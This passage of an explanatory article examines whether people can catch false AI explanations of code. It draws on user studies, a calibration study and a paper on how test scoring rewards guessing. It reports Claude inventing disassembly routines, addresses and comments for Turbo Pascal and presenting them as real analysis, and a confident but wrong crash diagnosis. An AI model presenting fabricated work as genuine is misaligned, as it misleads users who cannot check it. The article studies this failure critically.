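Wrong addresses don't prove that Claude invented the code, because it could have copied real instructions and numbered them badly. So rep_lodsb searched the whole file for the code. The best instruction to search for is `mov al, 0E8h`, since its bytes don't depend on where anything is in memory. `B0` means "put the next byte into AL", and the next byte is `E8`. If `EmitCall` were in the program as Claude wrote it, the file would have to contain `B0 E8`, but that pair doesn't appear anywhere in it.

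The absence of `B0 E8` disproves the routine, because the routine would have to contain that pair of bytes. Finding the pair would have done much less to confirm the routine. The file has 39,730 pairs of neighbouring bytes, and only 65,536 different pairs are possible, so `B0 E8` could easily have turned up by coincidence. The search takes a few seconds in a hex editor, a program that displays a file's raw bytes, and doesn't require understanding the rest of the code.

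Dornier's listing shows how version 3.01A does the same job. Its routine for writing a call first calls another routine, `ecode`. Two bytes of data, `01 E8`, directly follow that instruction. `ecode` reads the first as a count, copies that many of the following bytes to the output, and resumes the program after them. The compiler therefore contains the byte `E8`, but preceded by `01` instead of `B0`.

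Claude's version gets the arithmetic right. A call records the distance from the end of the instruction to its target, and both Claude's routine and the real one subtract the current position and then 2. But every compiler for this family of processors must do that calculation, so Claude did not need the file to get it right.

The real counterpart of `EmitByte` has 43 instructions, while Claude's has six. Before writing a byte, the real routine checks whether it still has to add instructions that save any of three registers. Afterwards it advances two counters and checks that there is room left. In one mode, used to find the source line where a user's program crashed, it doesn't write the byte. The compiler goes through the source code again, counting bytes until it reaches the position of the crash, and then shows the user that line. Claude's annotation said that every compiled instruction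 flows through its six-instruction routine. This is close to the truth about the purpose of the routine in 3.01A, which does send its output through a single routine, but Claude invented the code. Version 3.02A may differ from 3.01A in some details, though the missing `B0 E8` suggests that it does not load the call code the way Claude showed.

### A return that would break the program

Another suspicious instruction was a `ret 1` in the routine that passes requests to DOS, the operating system. Programs save values on a stack, where the last value in is the first one out. A plain `ret` removes the return address from the stack and jumps to it. According to *RET*, a reference page on the instruction, if a number follows `ret`, the processor also removes that many more bytes from the stack.

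On this processor, everything on the stack takes two bytes, so dropping one byte leaves the program reading halves of two different values. If the next two values on the stack are 1234 and 5678 in hexadecimal, their bytes are `34 12 78 56`, because the processor stores the lower half of each value first. After a `ret 1`, the program skips the `34`, reads `12 78` and gets 7812 instead of 1234. If 1234 was a return address, the program would jump to the wrong place.

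According to Claude's page, every request to open, read or write a file goes through this routine. With the `ret 1`, Turbo Pascal would probably have crashed the first time it used a file. The code therefore cannot be right as written, but unlike the search for `B0 E8`, the `ret 1` doesn't show that Claude made it up, because Claude might have mistaken some other bytes for instructions.

### Misread bytes and invented code

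That kind of mistake did occur. Claude had apparently used NDISASM, a free disassembler that, as NASM's *Ndisasm* explains, will "faithfully plough through" any data it meets and turn it into instructions wherever it can. Turbo Pascal contains a lot of text, such as the words "Write block to file", and the disassembler treated this text as code. The five letters of "Write" make three valid instructions:

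| Letters | Bytes | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| W | `57` | save DI on the stack |
| ri | `72 69` | jump if the last result was below zero in unsigned arithmetic |
| te | `74 65` | jump if the last result was zero |

The two bytes after the call to `ecode` are harder to recognize as data because they lie in the middle of real code. As an instruction, `01 E8` means "add BP to AX", and an analyst who believed this would look for a sum that the program never does. The disassembler can also get out of sync at the end of a stretch of data and miss the first real instruction after it. NASM's manual describes options for marking where code begins, including an automatic mode, but warns that this mode doesn't find every such place.

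All these are misreadings of bytes that exist, so someone can correct them by decoding the bytes again or recognising them as text. `EmitByte` and `EmitCall` match no bytes in the program. Claude invented both routines, including their addresses, labels and comments. DeepSeek R1 had done something similar on a small scale when it put the number `0xDEADBEEF` into a function that did not contain it.

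Willison had asked Claude for readable code because he had only the binary. He therefore could not catch the invention as a reader normally could, by looking for the lines in the source code. Claude had produced both the instructions and the comments explaining them, so their consistency was no evidence that either belonged to Turbo Pascal.

A byte-level comparison avoids this problem. It translates the displayed instructions back into bytes, then looks for those bytes at the stated address and, if they are not there, in the rest of the file. Where an instruction contains an unknown address, the search can accept any two bytes in its place. `EmitByte` would have to match `50 8B 3E`, any two bytes, `AA 89 3E`, any two bytes, and `58 C3`. With a complete listing, one could also rebuild the whole program and check whether it comes out identical, but Claude's snippets were too few for that.

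Running a new program exposes any functions that the model invented, as Willison had argued in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. Nobody runs an annotated disassembly, so inventions in it aren't exposed this way.

### Why the page was convincing

Much of the page was correct, including hex dumps (printouts of a file's bytes) and some of the disassembly. A reader who checked a few rows of a dump against the file would have found an exact match and might well have trusted the assembly code next to it.

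The labels were also hard to fault, because they named parts that any compiler with an editor would have. A companion guide to the 3.01A listing, PC Engines' *Turbo Pascal 3.0 Compiler / Code Generation Internals*, first lists the usual parts of a compiler, including a parser (which works out the structure of the source code), a code generator, a symbol table and an error handler. Claude's map has a segment for each of these. But the guide then explains that Turbo Pascal "isn't your usual compiler", because its parser and code generator are mixed together. Claude drew them as two separate blocks, as in a textbook compiler, with 36.1% of the file for the parser and 7.1% for the code generator.

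Precise figures made the page look like the result of measurement, and some of them may be. Claude wrote that the program contains a single instruction for calling DOS, at address 0926. That is plausible, since 3.01A also has a shared routine for such calls, and searching for the instruction's two bytes, `CD 21`, would be a good first test. Other figures are inconsistent. Claude gave the parser 36.1%, the editor 14.8%, the code generator 7.1%, the DOS interface 1.2% and the routines for decimal arithmetic 5.8%. These total 65%, leaving 35%, but Claude wrote that everything else shares "the remaining ~25%". A reader could have caught this error without knowing assembly language, but catching it would not have revealed the invented routines.

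Willison's request may have contributed to the error. Turbo Pascal probably has more than 10,000 instructions, far too many to reconstruct and annotate on one page. Claude filled the segments with short pieces of code that looked as if they belonged there, when it could have labelled most of the program as unexplained. It is impossible to tell from one chat why Claude did this or how often it would happen again.

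### The check by GPT-5.4

A check by a second model, GPT-5.4, failed. Models' blind spot for their own errors can't explain the failure, because GPT-5.4 was checking Claude's work. It also had Claude's intermediate files, so it was not judging the page by its appearance alone.

The task was vague, though. Willison wanted to know whether there were any obvious hallucinations and whether the page appeared to use the right data. The hex dumps were real, so the page did partly use the right data. `EmitByte` is an obvious hallucination only to someone who counts its bytes or searches for them. A model that only read the code could have found it reasonable for the same reasons Claude wrote it that way. Willison's account doesn't say whether GPT-5.4 compared any of the instructions with the binary.

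Willison would have done better to make a narrower request, asking GPT-5.4 to work out the bytes of every routine on the page and report where they occur in the file. It would also have helped to test GPT-5.4 first, for instance by adding a made-up routine to a copy of the files. If it had missed the fake, Willison would have known that its report of no problems meant little.

### Claude agrees with its critic

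After the criticism appeared, Willison pasted it into Claude and told it to review the code again, mostly because he found the idea amusing. Claude agreed with rep_lodsb. It called the page a mix of genuine analysis and "wholesale fabrication", with invented assembly for "roughly half the binary". It also wrote that the invented sections look convincing to a casual reader.

Claude's admission that it invented the code is weak evidence by itself, because the prompt already contained the answer. ChatGPT had likewise accepted the researchers' suggestion of a fork bomb. A better test would require giving Claude an equally confident but false criticism of a section it had disassembled correctly. If Claude agreed with that too, its admission about the invented code would be almost no evidence at all.

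Parts of Claude's admission went beyond the criticism. rep_lodsb had shown that the code generator disassembly was invented, pointed to other suspicious code and dismissed the whole thing as slop, but had not estimated how much was made up. Claude separated real sections from invented ones and put the invented share at about half. It also wrote that the invented sections fail a byte-level comparison, which suggests that it may have made one. But Claude had just produced false percentages, so it could also have produced a plausible "roughly half" without counting, and Willison reports no independent count.

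The admission also does not show that Claude knew it was inventing code when it wrote the page. When it made the admission, it had new information, including the exact bytes to look for. If Claude really did carry out a second review, that would show at most that it was able to do the comparison but, the first time, had either not done it or ignored the result.

The evidence that the code was invented is rep_lodsb's search, which anyone with a copy of the file can repeat. Claude's review would have been more useful if it had included the same kind of evidence, such as a list of the routines it considered real and the position of each in the file. Willison could then have looked up a few of them himself.

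## People who worked from a model's explanation

A Hacker News reader who knew assembly language exposed the invented Turbo Pascal code. Most people who ask a model about code have no such reader to check the answer, so they have to decide for themselves whether to believe it, and they often act on it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well people make that decision, and one measured how much they gain from explanations that are mostly right.

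### Reverse engineering with and without a model

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two-thirds called the models occasionally beneficial and a quarter called them highly advantageous, though some complained that misleading answers wasted their time. The most popular use was asking for a summary of a decompiled function.

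The researchers then gave 48 of these people two programs of more than 400 lines each. Half the participants called themselves experts and half novices. One program was a server that obeyed remote commands, and the other stored encrypted files. Each protected a secret file, and participants had to explain in writing how someone could read that file. They had a model's help with one program, chosen at random, and worked without it on the other. Most of the available models, such as GPT-4o, dated from 2024. Participants could read the decompiled code but could not run it to test an explanation. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 queries to the models.

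Basque and colleagues gave each written solution up to 8 points and divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices earned 0.04 points per minute without a model and 0.07 with one, a rise of 98.55% when calculated from the unrounded rates. Experts without a model earned 0.08 points per minute, which was not statistically significantly different from the assisted novices' rate.

In their conference slides, Basque and colleagues say that the novices' gain often came from function summaries. They show a decompiled function called `sub_2609`, which consists mostly of shifts, additions and subtractions on variables such as `v4` and `v5`. The model summarized it as decrypting one 64-bit block with TEA, the Tiny Encryption Algorithm. A novice might need a long time to work that out, but can check it quickly. The function contains the number −1640531527, which a processor stores as `9E3779B9` in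 hexadecimal, the constant in TEA's published description.

The doubling may exaggerate how much more the novices understood. Five of the 14 specific facts that could earn a point across the two programs were the names of standard algorithms, which the models recognised especially well. The models gave suitable names to 85% of the functions containing such algorithms, while participants did so for 66%. For all other functions, the models managed 57% and the participants 65%. People could also raise their rate by finishing sooner, without understanding any more. Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' rate without a model as 0.06, which would reduce the gain to about a sixth.

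Not every novice caught up. Five experts and five novices had the ten highest rates on the program they solved with a model, but nine of the ten people with the lowest rates were novices.

Experts gained little or nothing overall. With a model, they got through four functions containing standard algorithms two to three times as fast, but spent much longer on two functions the researchers had written specially for the test. Basque and colleagues think experts used the time they saved on routine code to study the unusual parts.

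How people used the summaries may also have mattered. Participants who themselves added more names and comments to the code tended to understand more, but names and comments inserted by the model made no measurable difference. Participants also tended to understand a function faster when they read its summary and then renamed it by hand. Choosing a name forces people to decide what they think the function is for, so it may help them check the summary. But the association could also arise because people find a function easier to name once they understand it.

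### Three flaws that did not exist

Of the 96 written solutions, 20 contained at least one false statement about the program, split evenly between people who had a model's help and people who did not. Using a model therefore didn't make people more likely to get something wrong, but it may have led to a different kind of error. The three participants who described something that was not in the program had all used a model.

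All three reported that the server had a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. When they asked the model to look for vulnerabilities, it had suggested this flaw, each time in a different function. They spent more than three times as long as average on those functions, and according to the slides, all three handed in a wrong solution early. The server's real weakness was that it generated a decryption key from the current time, which made the key easy to guess.

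The slides compare the three inventions with the 1,517 responses and give a hallucination rate below 1%. Basque and colleagues found the inventions by reading the participants' solutions, so the rate leaves out any that participants rejected and doesn't measure how often the models were wrong. One expert, for example, recalled a model reporting a memory error that did not exist. Participants also used the command for finding vulnerabilities only 34 times, so three false reports that people believed is a high number.

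The paper doesn't report how many of the three were experts, so it can't show whether experts are better at catching a model's inventions. A summary of the study by EURECOM, a French research institute that took part, says that experts frequently followed false leads and that models' suggestions misled people in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support the second claim, because its 20% figure covers all the solutions with errors, and half of those came from people working without a model.

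People who used the vulnerability command more also tended to understand less. That could be because its answers misled them, or because people who were stuck were more likely to try it. A false report of a vulnerability is particularly hard to dismiss, because an analyst has to show that no input can trigger the flaw. In ordinary work, the three participants could have sent the server an overlong message to see what happened, but the study's rules did not allow this.

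### The Vendetect crash

A false explanation can also convince the person who wrote the code. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post from the security company Trail of Bits, a researcher describes such a case. The researcher had written Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied between two collections of source code. It gets the files and their history from Git, the program most developers use to track changes.

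A developer suspected that a new open-source tool contained stolen code and ran Vendetect to check. Vendetect crashed and printed a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when it crashed. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a complex recursive function (one that calls itself). Each unfinished call takes up memory, so a Python program can crash if the calls go too deep. Claude wrote a detailed bug report without hedging and submitted a new version of the function that used a loop.

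Vendetect's author had to review the change. The author had written the function months earlier, and Claude's explanation seemed plausible. The new version also stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its automated tests were failing.

The author went back to the original code, reproduced the crash and found the cause within minutes. The developer's collection contained two files whose names differed only in whether the first letter was a capital. Macs normally treat such names as identical, so Git stopped with an error. Vendetect had printed Git's error message, followed by the stack trace.

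Claude was right that deep recursion is risky in Python, but the data this function receives never makes it call itself more than a few times. Claude seems to have guessed from a familiar code pattern, like the people who assumed a loop comparing two lists would run to the end. The error message was evidence against its diagnosis from the start, because it came from Git, and Python has its own message for too much recursion.

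The rewritten function had stopped working, although the end of the crash looked like proof that Claude was right. This failure was dangerous in this tool because someone who suspects theft could easily take an empty result to mean that nobody had copied anything. The author noticed the problem by looking at the output and running the tests, and knew the tool well enough to find the real cause. The post doesn't say whether the developer had noticed that the output was empty.

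The author still finds models useful for summarising code, and recommends treating their work like that of a junior developer new to the project. The author later changed Vendetect to print a clearer message when two file names collide.

### How often people notice

The Vendetect story is a single case, told by the person who solved it. Experiments can show how often people notice such errors, because the researchers know in advance which statements are false.

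Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, so it is a description that a computer can check. Each participant saw ten functions and judged whether a model's assertion about each one was correct.

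One of the functions returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its false assertion included the condition `ret.count(value) == 1`. This counts how often a value occurs in the function's result, so it doesn't rule out repeats from the first list, though it appears to. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was right.

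Across all the functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the false ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their answers were right or wrong, and more experienced programmers did no better. Participants took an average of 123 seconds to reject a false assertion and 97 seconds to accept one.

Some of the assertions came with a comment that explained them in plain English. Kaufman and Murali found that, on average, the comments did not help, even when they were accurate. Participants did worst with incomplete comments, judging 54.3% of the assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was also significantly lower than with exact comments. One incomplete comment said that the result is sorted and contains elements found in both lists, but left out that each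 appears only once. Nothing in it is false, so someone who checked it only for errors would have found none. Participants were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none.

A small study of students produced similar numbers. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, gave 11 first-year students in Barcelona four programs, each with feedback from GPT-4 Turbo. The feedback identified real errors in two programs and was wrong about the other two. One of those two worked correctly, but the model listed problems that did not exist. Six of the ten students who judged this feedback believed it, and they rated its usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

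The two studies compare as follows:

| Study | What people judged | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | assertions about Python functions | 74% | 51% |
| Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez | feedback on students' programs | 16 of 21 (76%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |

The close match is probably a coincidence, since the student study used only four programs. In both studies, though, people accepted about half of the false statements and rejected about a quarter of the true ones. Many of the students who judged the feedback correctly had run the code. Some other students trusted feedback because it seemed "perfect", or distrusted it because it was confusing or contained no code.

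Beginners often cannot read the code well enough to do without a model's explanation. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners correctly understood code written by a model in only 52 of 160 attempts. Of the 32 students in that study, 20 already used models to explain code.

People who can't read code have to rely on the explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in data analyses by a model. Participants saw only a plain-language description of what the code did, which the researchers had checked and corrected where necessary. A note warned them that the model often makes mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus, but participants still missed many serious flaws. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of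 ten participants noticed, compared with eight of nine others who read a description divided into clear steps. These descriptions were accurate, so the study can't show how often non-programmers would notice a false one, though with the code hidden they would have had nothing to compare it with.

There is some evidence that careful reading helps. Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026). Those who said they read a model's code carefully also reported trusting its answers less automatically and accepting fewer bugs. These are the developers' own accounts, and careful readers may differ from the others in other ways. All but one of the developers had at some point accepted a model's code and later found that it contained a subtle bug.

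### Weighing the benefit against the cost

People's failure to notice false explanations matters more if models give them often. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) measured how often Claude did so in a real project, a 21,000-line Python program that Claude had written entirely. Two models checked the main statements in Claude's answers against the code and the project's records, and a person reviewed 400 of their verdicts. By one model's count, 91.1% of Claude's explanations of how existing code works were accurate, as were 89.3% of its statements about the cause of a problem. The other model's results were similar. But an answer usually contains several statements, and between a fifth and a quarter of the answers had at least one error. Leith studied only one project, where Claude explained its own code, so the rates could be quite different for unfamiliar or decompiled programs.

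As a rough calculation, suppose a model gives 100 explanations, of which 91 are right and 9 are wrong. If readers judged them as Kaufman and Murali's programmers judged assertions, they would accept about 67 of the right ones and 4 or 5 of the wrong ones. About 6% of the explanations they accepted would be false, compared with 9% if they had accepted everything. To get this small improvement, they would have rejected about 24 correct explanations.

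The calculation combines different people and tasks, and half the assertions in the experiment were false, which may have made participants more suspicious than usual. Still, it suggests that telling people to be sceptical is not enough. They need a way to identify which explanations to doubt, such as a test they can run or, if it proved reliable, a confidence score from the model.

The number of errors is also a poor measure of the harm they do. A reader who believes a wrong summary of a minor function may lose a few minutes, and may well notice the mistake when the next function doesn't fit. The three participants who believed there was a buffer overflow lost much more time and missed the real solution. If Vendetect's author had accepted Claude's change, everyone who used the tool afterwards could have received an empty report.

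In Basque and colleagues' study, the model seems to have helped novices more than it hurt them. Novices with a model worked faster on average than those without one, and made false statements about the programs no more often. The experts had less to gain because they could already read most of the code, so a single false lead could cancel out the time they saved on standard algorithms. People who used the model when they first opened a function also did better than those who came back to it later. This may be partly because people return to the model when they are stuck, but those who start with a summary also have time to notice where it conflicts with the code.

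## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A model's confidence can help readers decide which explanations to check only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Wording, figures and probabilities

"The function calculates the mean" sounds more confident than "the function appears to calculate the mean", but ChatGPT's early answers about Perl showed that such wording can be a poor guide to correctness. A user can also ask the model how confident it is, and it might reply that it is 90% sure. The model writes that figure the same way it writes the explanation, so the figure can be just as wrong.

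A language model also computes probabilities that chatbot users normally don't see. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. After "the function calculates the", it might give "mean" 0.7 and "median" 0.1. These numbers measure how likely a token is to come next, not whether the sentence is true. Low probabilities also don't necessarily indicate uncertainty about the code. A model that has correctly identified that a function finds the median might split the probability between "finds the median" and "returns the middle value", so each gets a lower probability although both are correct.

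### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the explanations it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how far confidence is from the truth. A right explanation counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The score is the average squared difference between these values and the confidence given for each explanation. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

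Suppose a model gives four explanations, of which three are right, and is 90% confident in each. The right ones contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.84 divided by 4, or 0.21. The first row of this table shows that model, and the other rows show two alternatives:

| Confidence in the three right explanations | Confidence in the wrong one | Brier score | Skill score | Calibration error |
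|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

The skill score compares the Brier score with the Brier score from always stating the overall success rate, here 0.75. A perfect skill score is 1, and a negative one is worse than always stating that rate. To get the calibration error, one groups the explanations by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share that were right, weighted by group size.

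The skill score is more informative than calibration error for a reader who wants to know which explanations to doubt. The model in the middle row has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding what to check because it is the same for every explanation. The model in the last row has as much calibration error as the first, but its confidence clearly separates the wrong explanation from the others.

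### Confidence scores for code summaries

Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, tested whether token probabilities can show which summaries are good. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder summarise 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions. Each prompt included similar functions with their developers' comments as examples.

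To measure calibration, the researchers marked each summary as good enough if it was sufficiently similar to the developer's own comment. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning instead of spelling. They chose the cut-off using an older set of 210 Java functions for which people had rated how closely a machine's summary resembled a human's. BERTScore agreed with those ratings fairly well. Given one summary people had found similar and one they had not, it would score the similar one higher about 86% of the time. With the main cut-off, between 13% and 26% of the models' summaries counted as good enough.

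Virk and colleagues then combined the token probabilities into one confidence figure for the whole summary by taking their geometric mean. They didn't use the product because it would give long summaries low scores. For 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the product is only 0.12, while the geometric mean is 0.9.

| Language and model | Good enough | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, rescaled | Skill score, raw | Skill score, rescaled |
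|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java: Code Llama | 26% | 0.31 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Java: DeepSeek-Coder | 23% | 0.34 | 0.02 | −0.53 | 0.11 |
| Java: GPT-3.5-turbo | 19% | 0.49 | 0.03 | −1.52 | 0.05 |
| Python: Code Llama | 23% | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.45 | 0.11 |
| Python: DeepSeek-Coder | 20% | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.65 | 0.08 |
| Python: GPT-3.5-turbo | 13% | 0.68 | 0.01 | −3.94 | 0.03 |

Taken at face value, the raw confidence scores were worse than having no scores. GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence in its Python summaries apparently averaged about 0.8, although only 13% of them were good enough.

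Rescaling corrects this by fitting a curve that maps raw confidence to the observed success rate. If summaries with a raw confidence of 0.8 are good enough 13% of the time, the curve maps 0.8 to 0.13. When Virk and colleagues fitted the curve on some software projects and tested it on others, the calibration error almost disappeared.

But such a curve normally leaves the summaries in the same order, so it corrects overconfidence without making the scores better at separating good summaries from bad ones. A skill score of 0.11 means that the squared errors are 11% smaller than if every summary had received the same confidence score. Virk and colleagues regard this as very high, noting that the German weather service requires only 0.05 for a good forecast and that the news site 538 reached about 0.13 for World Cup matches. But it helps someone reading code only modestly. For Code Llama's Python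 summaries, a well-calibrated confidence score with that much skill would typically be only about 14 percentage points above or below the overall rate of 23%, so few summaries would score high enough for a reader to accept them unchecked.

In Code Llama's Java summaries, the typical probability of a token rose above 0.9 after about 20 tokens. This makes sense because once a model has written "adds up the numbers and divides by", it can give a very high probability to "how many there are", whatever the code does. When Virk and colleagues counted only the early tokens, the Brier score improved significantly for some combinations of model, language and prompt, but not for others.

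They also give an example of two summaries, one good and one not, with raw confidences of 0.82 and 0.81. Their method changes these to 0.87 and 0.42. A rescaling curve alone could hardly separate two such similar numbers so widely, so the method must have used other information, perhaps the early tokens.

Asking the models to judge their own summaries, much as a chatbot user might ask "how sure are you?", did not work. When GPT-3.5-turbo had to answer "true" or "false" about a summary, it gave "true" a probability above 0.9 in 94% of cases. Rescaling these probabilities moved nearly all of them to the overall success rate, so they contained almost no information about which summaries were good. The models also did badly when asked to rate a summary from 1 to 4, even when Virk and colleagues collected several ratings and took the most common one.

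All three models are old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) covers calibration in code models generally, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) covers security, and *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) covers when to rely on a model's prediction.

### Resemblance and truth

Even a perfectly calibrated score of this kind would give only the probability that a summary resembles what a developer would have written, not the probability that it is true. Virk and colleagues say so, and they have reasons for measuring similarity. In an earlier survey, developers said similarity to human comments was one of the things they look for in a summary, and in another study people understood code better with human summaries than with machine-written ones.

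A summary can resemble the developer's comment and still be wrong, or differ from it and still be correct. The summary with a confidence of 0.42 contained nothing false and only left out something the developer had thought worth mentioning. Virk and colleagues also acknowledge that developers write comments for different purposes, some to say what a function does and others to say how or why, so two correct summaries may have little in common.

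A false summary may also closely resemble the human one. If the author of the `average` function had described it as "calculates the average of a list", a model that wrote "calculates the mean of a list" would probably score better than one that correctly wrote "sorts the values and returns the one in the middle". A confidence score trained on such comparisons could give high confidence to guesses based on the function's name. Computing the scores for the programs in the Face/Off experiment would show whether confidence falls when the names are false.

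Rescaling also requires many functions with human-written summaries. Someone reading decompiled malware has none, and would have to use a curve fitted to ordinary source code, where names and comments make the task much easier.

### The reward for guessing

Models may be overconfident partly because of how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student taking an exam. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, the student should always guess. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average.

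Suppose a test scores answers only as right or wrong. One model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions and admits that it doesn't know the other 30. A second model knows the same 70 answers, guesses the rest and gets 3 of them right. The second model scores higher, 73 to 70, although it has made 27 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined score answers this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software and get credit only if the repaired program passes its tests.

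They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a required confidence of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper's own list of examples gives 2, which doesn't fit the formula.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. If the second model in the example above had faced this penalty, it would have finished with 73 − 81 = −8 points against the first model's 70.

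The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone about to run an unknown shell command might want 99%, which means a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer, while 50% might do for a rough idea of what a file is about. A user could put such a threshold in an ordinary prompt, but the model may not follow it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The instructions to verify names also had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

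### When the code is in front of the model

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why errors arise during the initial training on large amounts of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

Much of this doesn't apply to explaining code, because the answer to "what does this function return?" is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues' example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is a closer comparison. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. They attribute such errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task, so a better model or more careful reading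 can fix them.

Claims about a piece of code's purpose sometimes depend on facts that are not in the code. The Bitcoin snippet, for instance, doesn't show what `z` stands for. A model must have learned the meaning elsewhere, or its explanation should state that the meaning is unknown.

The argument about scoring applies whether or not the answer is in the prompt, and it may even be stronger for code summaries, because the usual tests compare a summary's wording with a developer's comment. A plausible false summary often shares several words with that comment, while "I can't tell what this function is for" shares almost none. In Shen and colleagues' study, even GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of shuffled programs earned points, whereas a refusal would have earned almost none. How much this affects a model's behaviour depends on how much its developer uses such tests to train it or to choose between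 versions.

The scoring argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but Kalai and colleagues did not train two models under different scoring rules to test whether the penalty makes a model more honest. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. This fits their account, but choosing between four options is much simpler than explaining a program.

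Changing the scores would also help only with errors that the model has some reason to doubt. People who misread an instruction usually don't notice, and a model that mistakes a function definition for a command that does nothing may be as sure of that reading as of a correct one. If so, a penalty for wrong answers would not stop it from giving the wrong explanation.

Another difficulty is that an explanation contains many statements. For simplicity, Kalai and colleagues count an answer as an error if any part of it is false, though they acknowledge that considering degrees of error would be natural. By that rule, Claude would look much less reliable in Leith's project than a count of its individual statements suggests. A model could also give an answer between a complete explanation and "I don't know", such as describing a function's steps with confidence and leaving its purpose open. That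 would have been a good answer to several of the decompiled programs that Codex misjudged.

An earlier version of the theory fits code even less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the kind of text the model was trained on. A correct description of a new function might therefore count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version takes the prompt into account.

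### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both ask for honesty about uncertainty. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, that Claude should acknowledge "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant" and avoid conveying beliefs with "more or less confidence than it actually has". Hedging every sentence would therefore break the rule, as would false certainty.

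This rule, too, hardly applies when the model has misread the code without noticing, because the model is then conveying exactly as much confidence as it has. But under the constitution, Claude's uncertainty should also be calibrated and based on evidence, and its page on Turbo Pascal did not meet that standard.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates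 Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

Both companies admit that their models fall short of these documents. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and that Anthropic will report such departures, for example in its models' system cards. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI writes that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". For someone reading an explanation of code, the most useful figure would be how often a model is wrong about code it has been shown when it doesn't hedge, compared with when it expresses doubt.

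## Checking a description against the code's text: ETF and ReFEree

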